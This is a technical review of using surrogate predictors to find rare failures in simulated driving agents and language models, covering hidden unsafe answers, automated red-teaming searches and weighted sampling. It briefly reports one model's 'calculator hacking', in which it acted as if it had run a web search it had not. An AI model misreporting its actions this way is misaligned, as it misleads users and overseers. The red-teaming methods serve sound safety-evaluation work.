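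This is still an easier test than rare failures would be, because the newer models failed on 48% and 25% of the combinations. Feng and colleagues also tested each task on a small, weak model and generally kept those on which it did harm, so a failure that only stronger models show was unlikely to get into the benchmark.

The results also don't fit the simple product g(x) · h(θ), in which every failure probability shrinks by the same factor. If the older Qwen model did harm in any of its four runs, it usually did harm in all of them. The newer one did no harm in four runs on 310 of these combinations, but on the other 388 it still did harm in 76% of runs on average. Its developers seem to have largely fixed some failures and barely changed others, and the older model's results are little help in predicting which ones they fixed.

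### Failures that appear only in stronger models

A weak model can't fail at a step it never reaches, just as a fuzzer can't find a bug in code that none of its inputs run. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found this pattern in agents on long security tasks. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before observing the state of the system it was working on. Gemini 3.7 usually got past that point but often failed later. These were failures of ability, but harmful behaviour can also depend on skills that an earlier model lacks.

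*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5 and three later models in the series. OpenAI found a new type of misbehaviour in one of them, GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A predictor trained on GPT-5's failures would have had no example of this "calculator hacking".

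Williams and colleagues also tested whether prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave could predict changes in a new one. They looked at kinds of harmful content, such as hate or extremism, whose frequency in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The old prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of 13 cases, about what chance would give. For extremism, no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the old prompts, although the rate in real use changed with every release. The test compared overall rates, not individual prompts, so it doesn't contradict the overlap that Feng and colleagues found. Deliberate attacks may transfer even less well, because a search can tune them to one model's weaknesses. Mitra (2026) found in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* that successful attacks on one generation rarely worked on another.

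Past failure rates were more useful than the old prompts. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model worked about as well overall as OpenAI's more elaborate method. That method takes a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and has the new model write the next reply. The method predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes and would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

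It could do this because it runs the new model on ordinary conversations, whether or not an earlier model failed on them. But a random sample is likely to include a new failure only if it is common enough. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

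## How well do surrogates predict the failures of simulated cars and robots?

Simulated cars and robots are useful for checking a surrogate because researchers can run the tests it would have skipped and count how many fail.

SAMOTA (Surrogate-Assisted Many-Objective Testing Approach, 2022) tests driving systems against several safety requirements at once. Its surrogates are classical response surfaces, such as polynomials and Kriging models, fitted to the results of earlier tests. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) explains that SAMOTA combines two searches. The global search fits surrogates to all the tests executed so far and looks for the best candidate to break each requirement that no test has broken yet. The local search groups promising tests into clusters and fits a separate surrogate to each cluster.

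Surrogates work when a short list of numbers can describe a test. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) leaves SAMOTA out of its comparison because each test is a sequence of up to 2,500 actions, and it is unrealistic to expect a surrogate to be accurate with such a long input.

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, trains a classifier on the agent's training log, as Uesato and colleagues did. It then changes a scene step by step to raise the predicted risk, rather than only picking the riskiest of many random scenes. It often starts from a scene that made the agent fail during training and, like NEUZZ, uses its network's gradients to decide what to change. Its most productive version, a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines scenes with high predicted risk, found 27 failures in 100 tests of the parking car and 42 in 100 tests of the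 driving car. Random testing found about one in each set of 100.

The classifier behind these results missed most failures. On held-out data from the logs, its recall was 17% for parking, 12% for driving and 48% for a walking humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella accepted low recall because a search only needs to find some scenes that fail, so they chose the classifier with the highest precision among those with at least 10% recall. If used as a filter with the same cut-off, the driving classifier would have discarded 88% of the failures.

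For agents whose logs contained few useful failures, they also tried predicting how close the agent came to failing. This raised the number of failures found from 3 to 12 for the humanoid and from 3 to 10 for the driving car. It didn't help with parking, where they measured closeness by episode length, which may only reflect how far the car started from its slot.

### DreamTest: predicting the whole episode

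INDAGO's classifier goes straight from the starting conditions to a verdict. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, used a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what happens next in an environment. Their surrogate, DreamTest, generates an imagined episode and estimates whether it ends in failure:

1. **Learn from the log.** The log records what the agent observed and did at every step. The network learns to predict the next observation, the agent's next action and the chance that the episode ends at each step. From the final steps alone, it also learns to predict whether an episode that ends there has failed.
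2. **Set up an untried test.** The network turns the description of a new scene into a starting state.
3. **Roll the episode forward.** It predicts an action, then the next state, then another action, without running the simulator or the agent. Each step includes a random draw, so one scene can produce several different episodes.
4. **Score the test.** For each imagined episode, DreamTest calculates

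   score = Σ (chance that the episode ends at step t) × (failure prediction at step t),

   and averages the scores over all the episodes.

Suppose an imagined car has a 40% chance of ending its episode at a sharp bend, where the failure prediction is 0.9. Otherwise it reaches the finish, where the prediction is 0.05. The score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

The weights matter because the failure predictor was trained only on final steps, so its output in the middle of an episode means little unless the episode is likely to end there. When Xu and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a plain one over all steps, AUPRC on the driving task fell from 0.39 to 0.16. A classifier that used the same trained network but no imagined episodes scored 0.18. For the humanoid, leaving out the imagined episodes made almost no difference, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether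 the robot falls.

The imagined episodes are rough. An imagined car sometimes drives on past the point where the real one crashed, which pushes the test's score towards zero. The scores can still be useful for ranking the tests, but a score of 0.01 doesn't mean a 1% chance of failure.

### Outdated labels

Some labels in a training log are out of date by the time training ends, because the finished agent can pass tests it failed earlier or fail tests it once passed. When Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged tests with the finished agents, the outcome changed for 2.0% of parking scenes, 7.9% of humanoid poses and 10.0% of driving tracks.

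Even 2% is a lot when failures are rare. Of the 4,547 parking scenes they reran with the finished agent, only about 118 had failed in the training log, and 71 of those now passed. Another 20 had passed in the log but now failed. So about 60% of the logged failures were out of date, and the log listed about 30% of the finished agent's failures as passes.

Some of the changes are probably due to chance. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. If the same agent ran the same poses twice and its outcomes were partly random, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. The parking changes are much more lopsided, which suggests that the car improved. To allow for randomness, Biagiola and Tonella ran each humanoid and driving test ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed more than half the runs.

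### Ranking failures and clearing passes

The table shows how well DreamTest ranked held-out tests from the logs, using the finished agents' outcomes. Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five other surrogates, including INDAGO's classifier and the types of model SAMOTA uses.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (AUPRC of a random ranking) | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
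| AUPRC, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| AUPRC, best other surrogate | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| AUROC, DreamTest | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

DreamTest's AUROC is nearly the same on all three tasks, but its AUPRC is 3.5 times as high for driving as for parking, where failures are much rarer. Its AUPRC on parking was twice that of the next best surrogate and more than eight times that of a random ranking. It is still far from reliable, because a tester working down the list to find every failure would see about seven in eight flagged scenes pass, on average. The AUPRC estimate is also imprecise, because each test set contained only about 14 failures.

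DreamTest did worse when the car had to park in slots that never appeared as goals in its training data, with an AUPRC of 0.067 and an AUROC of 0.63. Xu and colleagues give no base rate for these scenes, but INDAGO's classifier had an AUPRC of 0.039 on them and an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The base rate was therefore probably around 4%, which would make DreamTest's AUPRC less than twice that of a random ranking. DreamTest did better on starting positions outside the range in its training data, which were also unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.81.

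The same surrogate was useful for finding failures. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of ten DreamTest models and used them to guide a search that proposed 50 parking scenes. On average, 14.5 of these produced failures that weren't in the log, compared with 0.5 when scenes were chosen at random. The best search using another surrogate found 11.2.

A simpler experiment shows why this doesn't make the remaining tests safe. The ten models ranked 3,000 random parking scenes, and the researchers ran the top 50, which contained 6.6 new failures on average. If the finished agent fails in 1.4% of such scenes, the top 50 were about nine times as likely to fail as random scenes. But the 3,000 scenes would have contained about 42 failures, so about 35 would remain in the 2,950 that weren't run. That is a failure rate of 1.2%, only slightly below the original 1.4%.

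Running more of the list catches more failures, but the gains come slowly. Suppose the scores of passing and failing scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.82, the tester would have to run about 65% of the scenes to catch 95% of the failures, and 85% to catch 99%. With an AUROC of 0.63, the figure for the unseen slots, catching 95% would take about 88% of the scenes. A surrogate can therefore be good at finding some failures but not reliable enough to rule out failures in the scenes left unrun.

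### New failures and rediscovered ones

A search that starts from logged failures may propose the same tests again. When DreamTest guided a genetic algorithm on the driving task, 36.8 of its 50 tests failed on average, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the log. The success rate was 74% counting every failure, but only 8% counting new ones. Ranking random tracks and running the top 50 found 12.2 new failures.

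Counting rediscovered failures can even make a surrogate look unnecessary. Biagiola and Tonella reran the parking car's logged failures without a surrogate and got 31 failures, more than the 27 from INDAGO's most productive search. This method scores zero on Xu and colleagues' count of new failures. Rerunning old failures can show whether the agent still has a known problem, but it doesn't test whether a surrogate can predict anything.

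Their definition of "new" is lenient, however. A test counts as new if it differs from every logged failure in at least one number after rounding to four decimal places. A search could therefore collect many new failures by repeatedly moving the car's starting position very slightly.

### How many kinds of failure?

To measure diversity, researchers sort the failures into clusters. They can compare the inputs, such as the shapes of the tracks, or the behaviour, such as the path the car took before it crashed. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread over k clusters:

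entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k,

where pᵢ is the share of the failures in cluster i. With two clusters, ten failures split five and five have an entropy of 1. A split of nine and one gives 0.47, and ten failures in the same cluster give 0.

INDAGO's 27 parking failures had an input entropy of only 0.02, so nearly all of them were variations on one kind of scene. A search that improves one scene at a time found only 13 failures, but their input entropy was 0.93. On the driving task, the genetic algorithm's 42 failures had an input entropy of 0.98 but a behavioural entropy of 0.13, which means the car mostly failed in the same way on very different tracks.

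Bartlett and colleagues used a search that rewards differences between tests as well as predicted risk. It found a median of ten parking failures of seven kinds. INDAGO found 14.5 failures but only five kinds, so it would have looked like the better method if only the total had been counted.

These comparisons depend on the number of clusters. Using two would group quite different crashes together, and using 40 may separate small variations of the same crash, so Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis for every number from two to 40. DreamTest usually covered the most clusters, but not with the genetic algorithm on the driving task, where its few new failures fell into 1.1 clusters on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accurate scores kept the search close to known failures, while the noisier scores of worse surrogates let it move farther away.

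Clusters only approximate causes, since two different flaws can send a car off the road along the same path. They also include only failures that at least one method found, so a method with 100% coverage may still have missed a kind of failure that the others missed too.

### Choosing roads for a self-driving car

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) describes SDC-Scissor, which filters existing tests, whereas the searches above create new ones. Each test is a road, and the simulated car fails if it leaves its lane. The surrogate uses features such as the road's length, the number of turns and how tight they are.

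In one experiment, SDC-Scissor had a recall of 82% and a precision of 65%, but the car was failing on close to half of the roads. A harder experiment used a pool in which about 5% of the roads caused failures. Over 30 rounds, SDC-Scissor judged 859 roads:

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Skipped | 10 | 549 | 559 |

The filter skipped 65% of the roads and kept 80% of the failures, whereas skipping the same share at random would have kept only 35%. However, 1.8% of the skipped roads still caused failures, about a third of the rate in the whole sample.

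The filter did much worse with a more careful driving program, which failed on 19% of its roads. Recall fell to 57%, and precision was 23%, barely above the base rate. Of the roads the surrogate predicted to be safe, 15% still caused failures. Surrogates trained on one driving program also did worse on another. Birchler and colleagues conclude that failures are harder to predict for cautious drivers than for reckless ones. This is a problem for triage, because safety testers usually hope the system they are testing is cautious.

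Researchers also compare such tools in competitions. In the 2025 event, entrants had to select roads to run (Birchler, Klikovits et al., 2025, *ICST Tool Competition 2025*). In 2026, they had to rank all the roads, with likely failures first. A ranking keeps every road, but a tester who stops early skips those further down.

The 2026 results use a score that measures how early the failures come in the test order. A random order scores about 0.5, and a perfect order scores 1 − f/2, where f is the share of tests that fail. A score of 0.80 would be perfect if 40% of the roads caused failures, but well below the maximum of 0.995 if only 1% did.

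ITEP4SDC, an entrant in the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition, predicts each road's failure probability from its curvature, angles and length (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026, *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*). It scored 0.79, but that score covers only the 5,941 of 41,600 sets of roads for which it returned an order (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*).

RoadFury, an entrant in a parallel competition, ordered every set and scored 0.80. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026) report in *ICST Tool Competition 2026* that it reached the first failure after an average of 52 seconds of simulation, compared with 146 for a random order, and the last failure after 3,273 seconds, compared with 5,781. The random figures are identical to those from the other competition, so RoadFury's order and the random order may not have been tested on the same roads. Taken at face value,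 the figures show that RoadFury finds the first failure almost three times as fast. Finding every failure still takes more than half as much simulation time as with a random order, and a tester would not know at that point that no failures remained.

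## Can a predictor tell which prompts hide failures of a language model?

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, it passes n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so a few safe answers are weak evidence against rare failures.

| Failure probability of the prompt | Chance that 5 answers all pass | Chance that 150 answers all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 59% | Almost zero |
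| 2% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 98.5% |

Safety benchmarks often collect only one or a few answers per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends collecting at least three. Three answers will expose most prompts that fail half the time, but a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing all three. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found occasional failures in every model tested, even at settings that make answers less random.

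Collecting hundreds of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. A surrogate could help by picking which of the prompts that have passed so far should get more answers.

### Hidden failures in 5,694 prompts

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried this on AIRBench, a safety benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and company policies. They tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model answered all 5,694 prompts five times, and then 150 times in a separate run. GPT-4o-mini judged every answer. A hidden failure is a prompt on which the model passed all five times in the short run but failed at least once in the long one.

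| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, short run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, long run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed, short run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed, long run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed the short run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

For Qwen, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, while the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled. Suppose, for example, that each of 100 prompts gets an unsafe answer 1% of the time. With five answers per prompt, a tester can expect five unsafe answers out of 500, from about five different prompts. With 150 answers per prompt, they can expect 150 out of 15,000, which is still 1%, but about 78 of the prompts will have failed at least once. A few answers per prompt can therefore be enough to measure the overall rate, but not to find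 the prompts that need fixing.

The predictor consists of 120 small decision trees and takes 1,059 numbers as input for each prompt. Of these, 1,024 come from an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and 35 are simple measurements such as length and readability. The predictor trains on the individual answers from the short run and none from the long run, so a prompt that failed twice contributes two failures and three passes. AIRBench groups its prompts by intent, and the version of the predictor that scores a prompt never trains on others from the same group.

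Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts that had passed all five times and checked how many hidden failures were in the top 10%.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts followed up | 493 | 561 |
| Hidden failures found | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| Share of all hidden failures | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Prompts not followed up | 4,430 | 5,049 |
| Hidden failures left among them | 589 (13.3%) | 174 (3.4%) |

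A random tenth of the prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures, so the predictor did 2.5 times as well as chance for Qwen and 1.9 times as well for Gemma. But it missed three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's. The share of prompts with a hidden failure was only slightly lower among those it did not select than among all the passing prompts (13.3% compared with 16.0% for Qwen, and 3.4% compared with 3.8% for Gemma). A low score is therefore very weak evidence that a prompt is safe, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn against using it as such.

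The difference between the models is larger than it looks, because Qwen had more hidden failures than could fit in the top tenth. Even a perfect ranking would have placed only 62% of them there, compared with all of Gemma's. The predictor also had far fewer unsafe answers to learn from with Gemma, about 180 in its short run compared with about 2,100 for Qwen.

A smaller experiment adds little evidence. Qwen answered each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT five times, then another 20 times. Without a safety instruction, the top tenth of the predictor's ranking contained three of the 21 hidden failures, compared with about two expected by chance. With the instruction, there were only two hidden failures, and the top tenth contained one of them.

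### Would more answers to every prompt work better?

Instead of using the predictor or random selection to choose prompts for follow-up, evaluators could collect a few more answers to every passing prompt. Following up 493 Qwen prompts takes 73,950 answers, which would be enough to give every passing prompt 15 more.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many hidden failures would turn up if the answers were spread evenly across prompts. A single answer per prompt would expose about 430 failing Qwen prompts, five exposed 771, and 150 exposed 1,554. Each doubling of answers per prompt therefore adds roughly 150 to 160 prompts. Going from five answers to 20 is two doublings, so an even spread should expose about 300 hidden failures, compared with 201 for the predictor. For Gemma, the same calculation gives between 42 and 84, compared with 40 for the predictor.

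Spreading the answers evenly would mostly find prompts that fail fairly often, since 15 answers to a prompt that fails once in 100 have only a 14% chance of including a failure. A predictor might be more useful later, for choosing which prompts to test with more than 20 answers.

### What the predictor learns

Much simpler methods do nearly as well. One finds the 20 passing or failing prompts closest in meaning to the prompt being scored, again from other intent groups, and counts how many failed in the short run. Another averages the prompt's similarity to the five closest prompts that failed.

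| Ranking method | Qwen: hidden failures in the top 493 | Gemma: hidden failures in the top 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 35 |
| Similarity to the five closest failures | 190 | 36 |
| Failures among the 20 closest prompts | 183 | 39 |
| Decision trees | 201 | 40 |

For Gemma, the decision trees found one more hidden failure than counting failed neighbours did, and only five more than picking the longest prompts. Picking the longest prompts didn't help with Qwen, so that method doesn't work for every model.

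The success of the neighbour methods suggests that much of the signal comes from resemblance to prompts that have already failed. This helps to find rarer cases of a known problem, but probably not a failure mode that produced no failures during the short run.

### Failures that 150 answers miss

The long run of 150 answers per prompt doesn't reveal every hidden failure, because a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers will probably pass all 150. The two runs were independent, so comparing them gives some idea of how many failures the long run missed.

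Eight Gemma prompts failed in the short run but passed all 150 times in the long one. The short run had five answers per prompt, so one answer to every prompt would produce about 8/5 = 1.6 failures from prompts like these. By the rule of three, a prompt that passes 150 times probably fails less than 2% of the time, so at least 1.6/0.02 = 80 such prompts would be needed to produce 1.6 failures. The long run therefore probably missed dozens of Gemma prompts that can fail, in addition to the 214 it found. This estimate is rough because it rests on eight prompts, and the judge may have been wrong about some of them. Nobody knows how well the predictor ranks the prompts that the long run missed.

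### When the judge is wrong

Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, affect both the labels that the predictor learns from and the outcomes used to check it. One of the two researchers scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with 160 of them. The judge caught 73 of the 96 answers that the researcher counted as failures, and also flagged 17 of the 104 that the researcher considered safe.

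Those 200 answers contained far more failures than the full runs. The judge flagged 45% of them, compared with 0.63% of all Gemma's answers, so its usual false-alarm rate must be much lower than 17 in 104. But with 150 answers per prompt, even a tiny rate matters. If the judge wrongly flags a safe answer with probability e, a perfectly safe prompt will appear to fail with probability

1 − (1 − e)^150.

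If e is one in 3,900, this comes to 3.8%, the same as the share of passing Gemma prompts that later failed. For Qwen, one false alarm in 860 answers would produce the observed 16%. A check of 200 answers can't rule out errors that rare.

The hidden failures are unlikely to all be random false alarms, because a predictor couldn't find random ones more often than chance. But the false alarms may follow a pattern. If the judge tends to mislabel safe answers about weapons as unsafe, for example, the predictor could learn to flag prompts about weapons. People would need to read the answers the judge flagged to find out how many of the 214 Gemma prompts really caused failures.

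Missed failures do less harm if they are random. If the judge misses a random quarter of unsafe answers, a prompt that fails 2% of the time still has a 90% chance of showing at least one failure in 150 answers, compared with 95% if the judge caught them all. But if the judge always misses a particular kind of unsafe answer, sampling more answers won't help, and the predictor will learn that the prompts that produce them are safe.

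The choice of judge can greatly change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. A check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, while a language model judge counted half.

### Common failures are easier to predict

Predictors look much better when the test set still includes prompts that fail often. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected one answer to each of about 6,000 prompts from seven open models. They trained five classifiers on prompts and answers, then tested them on the prompts alone. On the held-out prompts, 3.6% of answers were harmful, and four of the five classifiers had an AUPRC between 0.38 and 0.51, at least ten times that of a random ranking. At the chosen cut-offs,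 these four caught 59% to 67% of the failures, and slightly under half of their flags were correct.

Their labels are probably more reliable too, since the judge agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 93% of 1,050 answers. But the task was easier, because nearly half of the prompts were harmless and a classifier can do well by separating ordinary requests from malicious ones. Broadwater and Broadwater used only prompts from a safety benchmark, and removed every prompt that had failed in five answers before they ranked the rest. A tester who has already fixed the obvious failures is in a similar position.

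Mishra and colleagues also found that models often fail on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts on which at least one model failed, 159 caused only one model to fail and 18 caused all seven to fail. Some of this is chance, because each model answered only once. But on 43 prompts, all three of Google's Gemma models failed and none of the others did, which suggests that related models share weaknesses. A surrogate that reads only the prompt gives that prompt the same score for every model, so it can't predict these differences unless the tester trains a separate surrogate for each model.

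### Searching for prompts that fail

A surrogate can also guide a search for failing prompts, which doesn't require it to clear the rest. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used a Gaussian process, the type of model behind the Kriging surrogates described earlier. It takes a prompt's embedding and predicts how offensive the chatbot's answer will be, along with an uncertainty. The search starts with random prompts, then repeatedly picks a batch that could score high on

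predicted offensiveness − λ × similarity to the failures already found,

where λ controls how much variety matters. It runs the batch and updates the surrogate.

In one experiment, the search picked 20,000 prompts from a pool of a million to run on the chatbot BlenderBot. The chatbot failed on 10.3% of them, compared with 0.8% of randomly chosen prompts. At the 0.8% rate, the pool contained about 8,000 failing prompts, so the search found roughly a quarter of them by running 2% of the pool and missed about 6,000.

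Part of this gain didn't depend on learning about the chatbot. Running the 20,000 prompts that themselves looked most offensive gave a failure rate of 7.8%. The search looks for high scores from the classifier that judged the answers, so it is also vulnerable to that classifier's errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures may be false positives.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that searches for failures without a surrogate. It describes a prompt by features such as its topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors. A language model turns each combination of features into a prompt, the system under test answers it, and a judge scores the answer. An evolutionary search then recombines the features of the prompts that got the worst answers. STELLAR runs every prompt it generates, so it can't wrongly skip one, but it also doesn't avoid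 any test runs. On average, it found 2.5 times as many failures as the comparison methods. In the safety tests, 27% of its prompts made GPT-5-Chat fail, compared with 80% for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

A follow-up paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), measured the variety of failures by sorting them into clusters and comparing equal-sized samples from each method. In the safety tests, STELLAR's failures covered 50% of the clusters on average, and those from random testing covered 65%. On the open model GPT-OSS-120B, STELLAR found about 155 failures to random testing's 21, but covered only 25% of the clusters, compared with 54% for random testing. Rewarding the search for finding varied failures raised its average coverage to 60% but reduced the number of failures it found. Because the samples were the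 same size, STELLAR's full set of failures might still include more kinds than random testing's.

### Tests on larger models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of surrogates on leading models, but it looks for mistakes in reasoning rather than unsafe answers. The Google DeepMind system trains a Gaussian process on other models' results to pick questions the target model will probably get wrong. Another language model then writes new questions in the same style, on topics chosen for variety.

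GPT-5 failed on 18.9% of the general reasoning questions written with guidance, compared with 5.1% of those written without it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 24.6% and 8.3%. The difference almost disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 33.0% and 30.3%, although that model still failed much more often on guided maths questions than on unguided ones.

These labels also contain errors. The reference answers came from Gemini 3 Pro, which got eight of the 80 questions that people checked wrong. On five of those eight, the model under test made the same mistake, so the system would have counted its failure as a pass.

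The hidden-failure experiment would be harder to repeat on a very reliable model. If only one answer in 10,000 is unsafe, five answers to each of AIRBench's 5,694 prompts would contain about three failures, compared with about 180 for Gemma. The predictor would have almost nothing to learn from, so the tester would need failures from a weaker model or from a search. Either source could miss failures unique to the model under test.

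## Can a surrogate guide sampling without biasing the measured failure rate?

Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used on simulated agents, is the alternative to skipping tests. The surrogate's predictions set each test's chance of being run, and each failure found counts as 1 divided by that chance. The estimated failure rate is then correct on average even if the surrogate is poor, provided every failing test has some chance of being run.

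In the first section's example, 100 of the 10,000 tests would fail. The surrogate flags 500 tests, which contain 80 of the failures, and the other 9,500 contain 20. If the tester runs every flagged test and gives each of the others a 1 in 19 chance of being run, that makes about 1,000 runs. Each failure found among the flagged tests counts as 1 and each found among the others counts as 19, so the estimate averages 80 + 20 = 100 failures, the true number. Its typical error is 19 failures, compared with 30 for 1,000 tests picked at random.

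If the surrogate were useless, the flagged tests would contain only about five failures. The estimate would still average 100, but its typical error would be 41, so a bad surrogate can make the estimate less accurate than using no surrogate.

### When a rarely sampled failure has a large weight

A tester who trusts the surrogate may want to run fewer of the unflagged tests. The table shows how this affects the estimate, with the chance of each result in brackets.

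| Chance of running each unflagged test | Unflagged tests run, on average | Estimate if none fails | Estimate if one fails | Estimate if more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 19 | 500 | 80 (34%) | 99 (38%) | 118 or more (28%) |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 80 (82%) | 180 (17%) | 280 or more (2%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | 80 (98%) | 1,080 (2%) | 2,080 or more (0.02%) |
| Zero (triage) | 0 | 80 (always) | – | – |

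The estimates in the first three rows all average 100. But when the chance is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is 20% too low in 98% of evaluations and about 11 times too high in most of the others. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs an evaluation only once.

The tester also gets no warning that an estimate is too low, because 80 failures that each count as 1 make the result look precise. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe the same problem in language models, where a tester can't use the observed weights to confirm that the sampling covers unobserved failures. They conclude that a signal used to guide sampling needs high recall but not high precision. A false alarm only wastes a run, but a failure that the signal misses is rarely sampled and has a huge weight when it is.

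### Choosing which answers to grade

Sometimes most of the effort in a test goes into finding out whether the answer is right. Active testing uses a surrogate to choose which items a person should label, then weights the results. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models. Older versions retrained the surrogate after each new label. Berrada and colleagues instead put a small set of labelled examples (usually 50) in a language model's prompt and used that model as the surrogate without updating it afterwards.

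Their surrogate gives an item a higher chance when its own prediction disagrees with that of the model under test. Since the tester never labels the same item twice, the weights have to allow for a shrinking pool. With N items in the pool and M labels to spend, the item drawn at step m gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the chance the item had of being drawn at that step. Random sampling makes q equal to 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. Berrada and colleagues don't let an item's chance fall below about a tenth of that, which keeps every weight below about 10 and rules out anything like the third row of the table.

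The experiments used versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Active testing typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32%. With random sampling, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction would take about 47% more labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size.

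One of their experiments is closer to triage, because the labels already existed and they used the surrogate to choose which items to run through the large model. This beat random selection on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

With a weak surrogate, the method is usually about as accurate as random sampling, but it can be moderately worse. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the smallest surrogate got 25% right, the same as guessing, and its estimates were about as good as those from random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate that got 42% right gave squared errors 17% to 40% higher than random sampling when it guided the testing of the strongest model.

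In the clearest failure, sampling guided by a strong surrogate had 3.4 times the squared error of random sampling after 400 labels on one sentiment dataset. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels, and the problem disappeared when they removed the suspicious items. A wrong label makes a correct answer look like a serious error. If the surrogate is confident of the same correct answer, it gives the item a low chance of being sampled, so the false error gets a large weight if the item is drawn. A judge that wrongly flags safe answers could distort a weighted safety evaluation in the same way.

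Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single evaluation by repeatedly resampling the items it labelled. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. But resampling can't include a heavily weighted failure that the tester never drew, so it wouldn't have helped in the third row of the table.

### Keeping the weights close together

These weights work less well when models write out full answers instead of choosing a label. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two adaptations of the method did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights of individual items, which become very large when the surrogate assigns high probability to an answer and the model under test does not.

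Their alternative sorts the items into five groups according to how much the surrogate's answers vary in meaning over ten attempts. The tester then labels a random sample from each group, and each group counts in proportion to its size. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

√(s(1 − s)) + 0.75,

where s is the average share of the surrogate's ten answers that agree with its most common answer. The square root is largest for groups where the surrogate is least consistent, but it can't exceed 0.5. The largest chance is therefore only about 1.7 times the smallest, so a misleading surrogate can't do much harm. It can't help very much either. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. For GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate, 22 labels did the work of 30.

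A surrogate's predictions can also be used in the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the average prediction over the whole pool and adds a weighted average of the differences between outcomes and predictions on the labelled items. The added term corrects the surrogate's errors on average, and the differences to estimate are small when the predictions are good. The method gave better estimates than existing methods on image classification and on numerical predictions from tables of data.

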